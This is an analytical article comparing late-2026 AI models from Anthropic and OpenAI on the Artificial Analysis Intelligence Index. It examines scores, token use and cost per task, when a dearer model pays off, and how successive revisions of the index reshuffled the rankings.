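### Which model Anthropic recommends for what

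Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for complex work such as building features and tracking down bugs in large codebases, coordinating several agents, and reading dense financial filings. One early tester used the model to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day. In Anthropic's own trial, Opus 5.5 cut loading times across a web application in 39 of 40 attempts.

Anthropic recommends Sonnet 5.5 for well-defined everyday jobs and, because it is faster, for work that goes through many quick revisions. Opus has an optional fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast, but it costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, four times as much as Sonnet.

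The agentic results at max effort don't match this division of labour very well. But Anthropic's advice is about ordinary use, in which Sonnet runs at high effort or below, and tests with complete written instructions may not measure the kind of judgement Anthropic has in mind for Opus.

One compromise is to use Sonnet for the routine steps and Opus for the hard ones. Aleinikov warns that switching models within a conversation can go wrong because neither model can read the other's reasoning. The new model receives the conversation without that reasoning, and no error message appears. Switching between jobs avoids the problem, as long as the finished work contains everything the next model needs.

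## GPT-6 Astra: 53 points with fewer tokens

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, calling it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists near-perfect scores on hard tests such as Tier 4 of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath (98%) and ARC-AGI-3 (99.9%). The Intelligence Index includes neither test, and Artificial Analysis' first result put Astra only level with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and, as Willison pointed out on his blog, still behind Anthropic's Fable.

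Astra cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* repeats the launch-day finding that Astra used fewer tokens than its predecessor, but not enough to offset its higher prices. On that evidence, a customer would have paid more for about the same quality.

### From second place to a tie

Four days later, after two changes to the tests, Astra was tied for first. Under version 4.2 it scored four points more than GPT-5.6 Sol and came second to Claude Fable 5.1. Under version 4.3 it led Sol by six points and tied with Fable 5.1 at 53.

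Much of the second change comes from the new edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. For the old edition, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Fable 5.1 at 91.4% and Astra's best setting at 89.9%. On version 4.0, Astra led by 7.1 percentage points, and that swing accounts for about 0.9 index points.

Harder tasks are probably the main reason, since the scores of two models that both pass nine tasks in ten can't differ much. But Artificial Analysis also switched the harness from Terminus 2 to mini-swe-agent, which may have contributed.

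### Results by test

These are Astra's results under version 4.3 at its lowest and highest effort settings, with the index points it earned at max:

| Test | Low effort | Max effort | Index points at max | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 1,253 Elo | 1,562 Elo | 8.0 | 15 |
| GDPval-AA | 1,419 Elo | 1,580 Elo | 5.4 | 10 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 59% | 68.5% | 3.4 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42% | 59.1% | 5.9 | 10 |
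| SciCode | 54% | 56% | 5.6 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience (standalone score) | 41 | 43 | 8.7 | 15 |
| GDP.pdf | 30% | 31% | 3.1 | 10 |
| AA-LCR | 80% | 81% | 4.0 | 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49% | 55% | 5.5 | 10 |
| CritPt | 26% | 32% | 3.2 | 10 |
| Total | | | 52.8 | 100 |

Most of the figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* and *GPT-6 Astra (low) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*. The points for AA-Omniscience are an estimate based on Astra's standalone score of 43 and hallucination rate of 51%. If that rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, Astra answered about 62% of the questions correctly and 19% wrongly. The total is then 52.8, which rounds to the published 53.

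AA-Omniscience also accounted for the largest part of Astra's six-point gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, about 2.5 index points. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% while accuracy rose by four percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never declined a question it couldn't answer, and Astra still guessed wrong on about half of such questions. Terminal-Bench added another 1.9 points.

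Astra led AutomationBench-AA, the test of business software, with Grok 4.6 close behind at 66.7%. Astra met every objective without breaking a guardrail on 41.6% of the workflows, against 32.1% for Fable 5.1 and 28.3% for Claude Opus 5.

Astra also led GDP.pdf, the test on long professional documents. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis reported 33.2% for Astra, 28.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.2% for Fable 5.1. On 9 September, the figures were 31% for Astra and 27% for Sol. A small change in how Artificial Analysis ran or graded the test would explain both drops. Astra's drop amounted to only 0.2 index points.

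Astra was weaker at office projects. It came third on AA-Briefcase, behind Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Its analysis was better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Sol still had the highest presentation rating of any model. On GDPval-AA, Astra was about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol.

One likely cause is that Astra ends tasks sooner. On GDPval-AA it averaged 24 turns per task at max effort, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Taking fewer turns reduces the cost but also leaves fewer chances to check and fix slides.

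### Where Sonnet 5.5 gained its three points

The office tests are also where Claude Sonnet 5.5 overtook Astra. The table weights each difference in the same way as the earlier comparison of the two Claude models, again assuming that the published gap is exact:

| Test | Weight | Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Effect on Sonnet's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 1,811 Elo | 1,562 Elo | +1.87 |
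| GDPval-AA | 10% | 1,838 Elo | 1,580 Elo | +1.29 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 64.1% at most | 59.1% | +0.50 at most |
| The other seven tests | 65% | – | – | −0.66 at the lowest |

Sonnet's lead on the two office tests is 3.2 index points, slightly more than its overall lead. The two models were roughly level on the other tests combined.

The Elo differences are somewhat uncertain because Sonnet's ratings are more recent and Artificial Analysis changed its rating method in between. Two later results provide a check. Astra didn't make the top 15 on the later leaderboard, *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, so its rating there was no higher than 1,653, which is at least 158 Elo points, or 1.2 index points, below Sonnet's. Astra's total also still rounded to 53 after the change, so the new ratings can have raised it from 52.8 by at most 0.7. If nothing else in the total moved, Sonnet's lead on the two tests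 was still about 2.5 points.

The tests on which Astra stayed ahead are less clear. The most likely are AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf, where it had clear leads over Fable 5.1, but Sonnet 5.5 is newer and may have closed the gap.

Either model could be ahead on Terminal-Bench. The 64.1% in the table is only an upper bound, while Anthropic's own figure of 70.6% would put Sonnet 1.15 index points ahead on this test. Astra leads on the older edition in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a leaderboard from another benchmarking company. It scored 87.3% to Sonnet 5.5's 83.1%, a difference of about four tasks out of 89, with both models in the Terminus 2 harness.

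So Sonnet's second place depended mostly on AI judges preferring its documents to other models', partly because of how they looked. Someone who needs a correct figure in a plain spreadsheet might notice little difference, but a consultant who sends slides to clients would probably notice more.

### Fewer tokens at a higher price

Astra used fewer tokens than almost every other model near the top of the index. At max effort it averaged 27,000 output tokens per task, about a third of Fable 5.1's 78,000 and a seventh of the 193,000 reported for Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries, and cites the Intelligence Index as evidence of the model's efficiency.

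Fable 5.1 is the simplest comparison because it had the same score and the same input and output prices as Astra. Astra cost $3.26 per task, 57% less than Fable 5.1's $7.63. At $50 per million, the difference in output tokens accounts for $2.55 of the $4.37 saved. The rest comes from using fewer input tokens, presumably because Astra took fewer steps and so reprocessed less of its earlier context.

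Astra's tokens cost five times as much as Sonnet 5.5's in every category, including $1.00 per million for reading cached text and $12.50 for storing it. The invented 200-step job that would cost $8.72 on Sonnet would cost $43.60 on Astra if both models used the same number of tokens. On the index, though, Astra cost less per task. Its average task would have cost about 65 cents at Sonnet's prices, compared with the $7.60 reported for Sonnet, which implies that Sonnet used nearly 12 times as many tokens, weighted by price.

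GPT-6 Astra cost about 60% more per task than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at max effort. Its token prices were 150% higher, which implies that it used a little over a third fewer tokens. Under version 4.3 of the index, Astra scored six points higher than Sol, a lead it did not have on launch day.

Astra also gave up little at lower effort, as these results under version 4.3.2 from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5* show:

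| Effort | Score | Cost per task | Output tokens per task | Writing time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 46 | $0.82 | 4,000 | 1.6 minutes |
| medium (default) | 50 | $1.54 | 10,000 | 3.5 minutes |
| high | 51 | $1.73 | 12,000 | 4.0 minutes |
| xhigh | 52 | $2.31 | 17,000 | 5.5 minutes |
| max | 53 | $3.26 | 27,000 | 8.8 minutes |

Astra's scores at low and max effort differ by only seven points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5.5. At low effort, Astra scored about ten points higher than Sonnet 5.5 and eight points higher than the older Sonnet 5 at max effort, which cost $5.09 per task. In early September, no model on the index matched the score of any of Astra's five settings at a lower cost.

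The four agentic tests account for about 5.3 of the seven points that Astra gained from extra effort, including 2.3 from AA-Briefcase. Scores on GDP.pdf and AA-LCR barely changed, so a customer who mainly asks questions about documents has little reason to pay for max. At max, Astra also took nearly six minutes to begin answering a typical question, compared with about six seconds at medium.

### Three points more or half the bill

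Astra shared first place for 15 days, and within another week both Claude 5.5 models had passed it. Either Claude model is a better choice than Astra for someone who wants the best result and doesn't mind the price, if their work resembles the index.

Astra scored 53 points and cost 45% less per task than Opus 5.5 and 57% less than Sonnet 5.5. If, very loosely, each index point meant one more successful job in every hundred, switching from Astra to Opus would cost $272 more per hundred jobs and bring five more successes, at about $54 each. Switching from Astra to Sonnet at max effort would bring three more, at about $145 each. On these figures, Opus could easily be worth the extra money where a failure takes a person two hours to repair, but Sonnet at max effort is hard to justify.

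But comparing every model at max flatters Astra, since Opus 5.5 at lower effort might have reached 53 points for much less than $5.98. (A customer who cared mainly about price could also drop to GPT-6 Sol.)

Vals AI's results show that Astra is not always cheaper than Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Opus 5.5 scored 87.6% at $0.50 per test, and Astra scored 87.3% at $1.34. The two used similar numbers of tokens there, so lower token use no longer offset Astra's higher prices. Sonnet 5.5 used about twice as many tokens as Astra but cost only $0.63. Fable 5.1 cost $3.07, however, so Astra's saving over that model was almost the same as on the index.

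Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 57 under the new tests of late October, one point below Opus 5.5, and cost $6.24 per task compared with $10.04 for Opus 5.5. OpenAI nevertheless lowered its prices in November. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs 20% less for input and output and 60% less for cached input. The cut for cached input matters most on long agentic jobs.

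## GPT-6 Sol: a lower score at a much lower cost

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026, the same day as Claude Opus 5.5. It scored 48 on the Intelligence Index at max effort, and Artificial Analysis put its average cost at $1.05 per task. It was priced at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told Franzen that these prices were permanent.

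GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.99 per task. Halving its token prices would have cut that to about $1.00 with no change in the model, so the whole saving came from lower token prices, and GPT-6 Sol must have used slightly more tokens, weighted by price.

GPT-6 Sol scored only one point higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and a single test can account for that. On AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 60%, which added 1.6 points to the index score. Allowing for rounding, GPT-6 Sol's results on the rest of the index were between 1.6 points worse and 0.4 points better.

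OpenAI's own tests show more progress. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement, reports about half as many factual mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol and much better results on the coding test FrontierCode. It also reports that Sol at xhigh effort beat Claude Opus 5 on Zapier's AutomationBench at 9% of the cost per task. Sol scored three points below Opus 5 on the Intelligence Index, so the tests OpenAI chose favored its model more than Artificial Analysis' tests did.

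### The same prices as Sonnet

For six days, Sol's counterpart at Anthropic was Claude Sonnet 5, which had the same token prices ($2 and $10). Sol scored ten points higher and cost about a fifth as much per task ($1.05 against $5.09). Anthropic then released Sonnet 5.5 at the same token prices, which scored eight points higher than Sol.

The two companies also recommend these models for similar recurring work, such as debugging. OpenAI kept the $2 and $10 prices for Sol's successors, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol.

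Reading cached text also costs $0.20 per million tokens with both models, so almost any difference in cost between them must come from how many tokens they use. Sonnet 5.5's reported cost of $7.60 per task is about seven times Sol's $1.05, so Sonnet used about seven times as many tokens, weighted by price.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 56 | 48 |
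| AA-Briefcase | 1,812 Elo | About 1,730 Elo at most |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 70.6% (Anthropic's runs) | About 52% at most |
| Output tokens per task | About 193,000 | About 65,000 at most |
| Cost per task | $7.60 | $1.05 |

The upper limits on GPT-6 Sol's scores on these two tests come from results for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored about 80 Elo points higher on AA-Briefcase and 12 percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench. GPT-6.1 Sol scored no higher than Sonnet 5.5 on AA-Briefcase in October and no higher than 64.1% on Terminal-Bench in November.

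Sonnet's lead on AA-Briefcase therefore accounted for at least 0.6 index points of the gap. Its lead on Terminal-Bench would account for at least 1.8 points based on Anthropic's figure, but Artificial Analysis must have measured a lower score, so the actual contribution was smaller. Most of the eight-point gap came from the other tests.

The upper bound on GPT-6 Sol's output tokens also comes from GPT-6.1 Sol, which cost $0.72 per task. That would pay for 72,000 output tokens if input were free. GPT-6.1 Sol produced at least 10% more output than GPT-6 Sol, so GPT-6 Sol produced at most about 65,000 tokens per task, and probably far fewer because input also costs money.

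Sol most likely also finished its tasks sooner than Sonnet 5.5, which takes about 35 minutes to write its average output. Sol would take that long only if it wrote fewer than about 30 tokens per second, and the larger GPT-6 Astra wrote about 51. However, *GPT-6 Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 beat Sol on both speed and quality in early independent coding tests.

### The four models side by side

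These are the results for all four models at max effort under version 4.3.2:

| Model | Score | Input / output price per million tokens | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $4 / $20 | Under 193,000 | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56 | $2 / $10 | About 193,000 | $7.60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $10 / $50 | 27,000 | $3.26 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48 | $2 / $10 | About 65,000 at most | $1.05 |

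The figure for Opus 5.5 is only an upper limit, because Sonnet 5.5 held the record for output. Sonnet's token and cost figures come from secondary reports.

Sol, OpenAI's smaller model, scored lower than Astra but cost about a third as much per task. Its tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's, so it used about 60% more of them, weighted by price.

### The cost frontier

A model is on the cost frontier if no other model scores at least as high for less money, or higher for the same money. Artificial Analysis calls this the Pareto frontier and draws it as a line on a chart of score against cost per task.

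Three of the four models were on the frontier when compared with one another at max effort:

- GPT-6 Sol was on it because it was the cheapest.
- GPT-6 Astra was on it because both models with higher scores cost more.
- Claude Opus 5.5 was on it because it had the highest score.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 was not, because Opus 5.5 scored two points higher and cost $1.62 less per task.

Rounding can't change Sonnet's position, since its score was at least one point below Opus's. Chance could, but even if the two models were really equally good, Sonnet would still be off the frontier because it cost more. To be on the frontier, Sonnet would have to be better than Opus, or its reported cost would have to be more than 27% too high.

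The model with the highest score is always on the frontier, whatever it costs, so being on the frontier doesn't make a model good value. On 7 September, Artificial Analysis included Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort on the frontier, though it cost more than twice as much as Astra for the same published score. To qualify, Fable 5.1 must have scored a fraction of a point higher than Astra before rounding.

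The frontier also depends on which models and effort settings are compared. In early September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the same score as Sol, 48, with token prices of $1.25 and $4.25. It wasn't on the frontier, so a model that scored at least as high must have cost no more per task. The cheapest such model on the frontier was Astra at medium effort, at $1.54 per task. Muse Spark therefore cost at least $1.54 per task, which is more than Sol, even though Sol's token prices are higher.

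Sol's advantage looks smaller against Astra's lower effort settings than it does in the table above. Sol at max effort falls between Astra at low and medium effort on both score and cost. A customer already using Astra could get most of the saving by lowering the effort setting.

### Sonnet 5.5 at lower effort

Lower effort would certainly make Sonnet 5.5 cheaper than Opus 5.5 at max. To reach the frontier, though, Sonnet would also have to beat every other model that scored as high. This table shows what it was up against, using results from versions 4.3 and 4.3.2:

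| Sonnet 5.5's score | A rival with at least that score | Cost Sonnet would have to beat |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (low effort) | GPT-5.6 Luna, max | $0.18 |
| 42 | GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.25 |
| 46 | GPT-6 Astra, low | $0.82 |
| 48 | GPT-6 Sol, max | $1.05 |
| 50 | GPT-6 Astra, medium | $1.54 |
| 53 | GPT-6 Astra, max | $3.26 |
| 55 | Claude Opus 5.5, max | $5.98 |

At low effort, Sonnet 5.5 almost certainly did not meet the requirement of costing less than 18 cents per task. Even Sonnet 5 with reasoning switched off had cost 42 cents on an easier set of tests.

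Sonnet 5.5 had a better chance of competing at the xhigh setting. Going from max to xhigh cut Astra's cost by 29% and its score by one point. The same changes would leave Sonnet 5.5 with 55 points at about $5.40, less than Opus 5.5 costs at max. But Sonnet's score depends more on effort than Astra's does, and if it lost three points, it would be competing with Astra at $3.26. Opus 5.5 also has an xhigh setting, and a 29% cut would lower its cost to about $4.25.

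So Sonnet 5.5 at lower effort was probably a sensible alternative to Opus, as Aleinikov's reading of Anthropic's cost charts also suggests, but still not on the frontier. OpenAI's models and a few Chinese ones already led at the cheaper end of the range.

Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found in July that for each of GPT-5.6 Terra's effort levels, some setting of Sol or Luna was either more intelligent at no extra cost or as intelligent for less. This may be partly why OpenAI released no new Terra in September.

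### The highest score or the lowest bill

One way to read the September results is that the top score matters most, because a failed job costs far more than the tokens. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* argues that a frontier model can be the best value even for a routine request if it gets the answer right the first time, which saves retries and review. The other reading is that cost per task matters most, because a business that runs thousands of jobs pays the difference every time. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* makes that case for large-scale document analysis, sorting customer messages and routine programming. (OpenAI sells models at both ends, so it has reason to like both arguments.)

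Which reading applies depends mainly on what a failure costs. The full cost of a job is roughly

price of the attempt + chance of failure × cost of a failure

A more expensive model is worth it when

cost of a failure > extra price / extra chance of success

Suppose again that each index point means one more success in a hundred jobs. Opus 5.5 costs $4.93 more than Sol and succeeds ten percentage points more often, so it pays off if a failure costs more than about $49. Astra at high effort, with 51 points at $1.73, is a useful middle option:

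| Cost of a failure | Cheapest choice overall |
|---|---|
| Under about $23 | GPT-6 Sol, max |
| About $23 to $61 | GPT-6 Astra, high |
| Over about $61 | Claude Opus 5.5, max |

If a worker's time costs $60 an hour, the thresholds are about 23 minutes and one hour of repair. Opus 5.5 at a lower setting might well lower the upper threshold. The exact amounts are unreliable, because index points aren't success rates and a half-point change moves the thresholds by several dollars. Still, Opus seems worth its price for a lot of professional work, where an hour of repair is not unusual.

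For programming, Popular AI similarly recommends Sol for routine features, repetitive edits and writing tests, and Opus 5.5 for changes across a whole codebase, unclear bugs, software architecture and unsupervised jobs where a bad run wastes people's time. By the same reasoning, Opus would be the better choice for a financial model that goes to investors, because an error might go unnoticed until it had done damage.

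At the index's average costs, 10,000 bulk jobs would cost $10,500 with Sol, $59,800 with Opus 5.5 and $76,000 with Sonnet 5.5 at max. If a person could fix each failure for $5, Opus's 1,000 extra successes would save $5,000 in repairs, but Opus would cost $49,300 more than Sol. Most bulk jobs are much smaller than the average index task, so the real bills would be lower. For the simplest jobs, such as sorting messages, GPT-6 Luna may be enough, and its tokens cost a twentieth as much as Sol's.

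If a program can check the results, as with code that has good tests, a customer could also use both models, running every job on Sol first and then only the failures on Opus 5.5. With 52 failures in a hundred, the average cost per job would be $1.05 + 0.52 × $5.98, or about $4.16. That is 30% less than sending everything to Opus, and the results should be at least as good. The saving would be smaller if the jobs Sol failed were also the expensive ones for Opus, which seems likely. Without a reliable check, the customer wouldn't know which jobs to send to Opus.

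## How the order held up under other tests

Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August 2026 and 51 in September on version 4.3, which has harder tests. Anthropic hadn't changed the model in between.

Other models lost points too, but not equally. These are scores at max effort from before and after the changes of early September:

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
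|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57 | 42 | −15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55 | 38 | −17 |

Astra was two points behind Opus 5 on the old tests and two points ahead on the new ones. The new tests are harder, which should separate the models more, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the table grew from 11 points to 15.

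Part of the fall came from Terminal-Bench, the test of command-line work. Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% on the old edition and 52.0% on the new one. The switch lowered Fable's index score by 3.9 points and Astra's by 3.1.

Smaller revisions can also matter. The August update moved most models by less than a point, but Artificial Analysis reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than the published gap between Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September. Raschka stores the date of every data pull in the gallery for this reason.

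### Fourteen months of changing tests

The first editions of the index, versions 1.0 to 1.3, lasted from January 2024 to February 2025. Since then Artificial Analysis has changed it more and more often (version 2.1 lasted a single day in August 2025). These are the editions since September 2025:

| Version | Start | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Added command-line work and customer support |
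| 4.0 | January 2026 | Added GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt; dropped MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | Newer editions of three agentic tests; dropped IFBench |
| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | New judge model for three tests |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf; dropped GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | New edition of Terminal-Bench; AutomationBench-AA replaced customer support |
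| 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 | September 2026 | New judges and a new way of calculating Elo ratings |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | Two new tests, three upgrades, three removals |
| 5.0.1 | November 2026 | Regraded CritPt |

By the end of October, none of the ten tests from January was still in the index in its original form.

Artificial Analysis revises the index partly because models outgrow the tests. It removed IFBench in June and GPQA Diamond, a science test, in September because they no longer separated the best models. It also revises the index to prevent gaming, and version 5 raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 45% to 60%.

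Both are good reasons, but Artificial Analysis had already scored the leading models on some of the new tests when it chose them, and the choice affected who came first. All the major changes of the autumn helped Astra against Anthropic's best models. This is probably a coincidence, because Artificial Analysis said in early September that it had been building parts of version 5 for months, so the plans were older than Astra. Still, a lead that appears only after a change of tests deserves some caution.

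### Version 5

Artificial Analysis launched version 5 on 27 October, a month after Sonnet 5.5's second place. The weights changed like this:

| Test | Version 4.3.2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 15% |
| GDPval-AA | 10% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 10% |
| SciCode | 10% | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | – | 15% |
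| AA-Omniscience | 15% | 15% (version 1.1) |
| AA-LCR | 5% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 10% (HLE-Diamond) |
| CritPt | 10% | 10% (version 2, hard problems) |

So 30% of the weight moved from office documents, short pieces of scientific code and reading long texts to two new agentic tests.

FrontierCode 2.0, from the AI company Cognition, has 132 private tasks in real open-source projects. A change that fails any essential check scores zero. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks that a model carries out from the command line, and the model must pass every check on a task to get credit for it.

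HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis cut AA-Omniscience from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed questions that were public or had become too easy, revised ambiguous or faulty ones, and added some new ones.

Astra's score on CritPt, the physics test, rose from 32% at max effort to 72% at high effort after the test changed. The CritPt team revised the 70 problems. Artificial Analysis then removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, and let models run Python code on the remaining 40. If Astra can also solve the 30 easier problems, it would get about 84% of the full set. The model was the same, so the revised problems and the Python tool must account for the difference. Many of the earlier failures may therefore have been due more to missing details or long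 calculations than to physics.

### Opus stayed first, Sonnet did not stay second

Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58, GPT-6 Astra second with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol third with 55. Anthropic and OpenAI made the top five models, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50.

The announcement didn't include a total for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its total can't have been above 55, because GPT-6.1 Sol was third with 55, so Sonnet had fallen from second place to fourth at best. Sonnet, Claude Fable 5.1 and a new GPT-6.1 Terra were all candidates for fourth and fifth place.

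Opus 5.5 scored 58 under both versions, but the two scores are on different scales. Astra's score rose from 53 to 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 52 to 55, though neither model changed. Comparing scores across versions would therefore give the false impression that OpenAI's models improved in October while Opus 5.5 did not.

Costs aren't comparable across the versions either, because the new tasks are longer. Astra's average cost per task rose from $3.26 to $6.24, and its average time from 8.8 minutes to 19.2. GPT-6.1 Sol's average cost rose from $0.72 to $1.27.

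Opus's lead over Astra shrank from five points to one. Four of the nine tests show where it was ahead and behind in October:

| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Effect on Opus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 42% | +0.60 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 63% | −0.60 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 64% | +0.40 |
| CritPt, hard problems | 10% | 61% | 72% at most | −1.10 at the lowest |
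| The other five tests | 50% | – | – | +1.70 at most |

The two new tests had opposite effects on the gap between Opus and Astra, and these cancelled out. Much of the narrowing came from the removal of GDPval-AA, where Opus had led Astra by nearly 290 Elo points, worth about 1.4 points on the index. The new version of CritPt probably helped Astra too.

The 72% for Astra is an upper limit because it comes from high effort, while the total of 57 comes from max effort. Chance and rounding could easily produce a one-point gap, so the evidence that Opus ranks first and Astra second is weaker in October than it was in September.

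HLE-Diamond gives some support to the idea that Opus does well because it knows more. Opus and Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but Opus scored 58% on the knowledge questions and Astra scored 50%.

Sonnet lost more than Opus did. It went from three points ahead of Astra to at least two behind, and the removal of GDPval-AA accounts for about 1.3 points of that change. Sonnet still had the highest AA-Briefcase rating of any model, 1,812, which gave it an advantage of at least 1.2 index points over Astra on that test. But Astra led by at least five percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science and at least four on HLE-Diamond, which together offset nearly all of that advantage. The two models tied at 42% on FrontierCode.

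Sonnet's second place therefore also depended on how heavily the index weighted office projects. That weight fell from 25% to 15% when the index dropped GDPval-AA.

Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, did much worse on the new tests. The best ones already available, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, were 26 points behind the leader under version 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind, but its developer had not yet released the promised weights. Most of the open models Artificial Analysis tried scored below 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science.

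### A different order at low effort

The larger effect of effort under version 5 also changed the order of the models:

| Model | Low effort | Max effort | Spread, version 5 | Spread, version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 58 | 23 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43 | 57 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | About 35 | 55 | 20 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | About 26 at most | 55 at most | 29 | 20 |

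Opus led Astra by one point at max effort but trailed it by eight at low effort, where Sonnet 5.5 was at least nine points below Opus. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, scored 36 at max effort, about ten points more than Sonnet scored at low effort.

Artificial Analysis, the source of Astra's results by setting, also lists it at 52 on medium effort, the default, and 55 on both high and xhigh. Max took twice as long as xhigh and scored two points higher. A customer who never uses max would have had good reason to rank Astra first in October, at least on quality.

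### Sol catches up with Astra

GPT-6.1 Sol scored four index points higher than GPT-6 Sol, and the gain was spread over many tests:

| Test | Improvement over GPT-6 Sol | Index points |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 12 percentage points | 1.2 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8 percentage points | 0.8 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 6 percentage points | 0.3 |
| AA-Briefcase | 4 points, converted | 0.6 |
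| GDP.pdf | 6 percentage points | 0.6 |
| GDPval-AA | 5 points, converted | 0.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 percentage points | 0.5 |

These add up to 4.5, so rounding or small losses elsewhere must account for the rest. A broad gain like this is more likely to hold up when the tests change, and in October GPT-6.1 Sol stayed close to Astra. OpenAI also raised the discount for reading cached text from 90% to 95%, which cut the price to $0.10 per million tokens. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.1 Sol, at every effort setting, was better than any cheaper model.

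OpenAI released the next pair in November. By 17 November the top of the index looked like this:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | About 62 or more |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 |

The 62 for GPT-6 Astra's successor is Astra's 57 plus the five points that Artificial Analysis says the successor gained. Opus 5.5's score had risen by one point, again without a new model. The most likely cause is the November regrading of CritPt.

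GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score for roughly 94 cents per task, about 15% of Astra's cost. Astra was OpenAI's best model when it came out eleven weeks earlier. GPT-6.2 Sol was also about a quarter cheaper to run than GPT-6.1 Sol at the same list prices, so it must have used fewer tokens. This fits OpenAI's promise in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* of better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

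The extra cost of Opus over Sol was much harder to justify in November than in September. In September, Opus 5.5 was ten points ahead of GPT-6 Sol and cost nearly six times as much. In November, it was only two points ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and cost more than ten times as much, if its cost was still about what it had been in October.

Google also moved back near the top. In October its best model was eight points behind the leader, and three weeks later Gemini 4 Carbon was third, ahead of every model in the September table. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were still Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest public models in early December.

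### Rankings made in other ways

All the scores so far come from one company's general index. Other rankings use different tests, and some use different judges or different harnesses.

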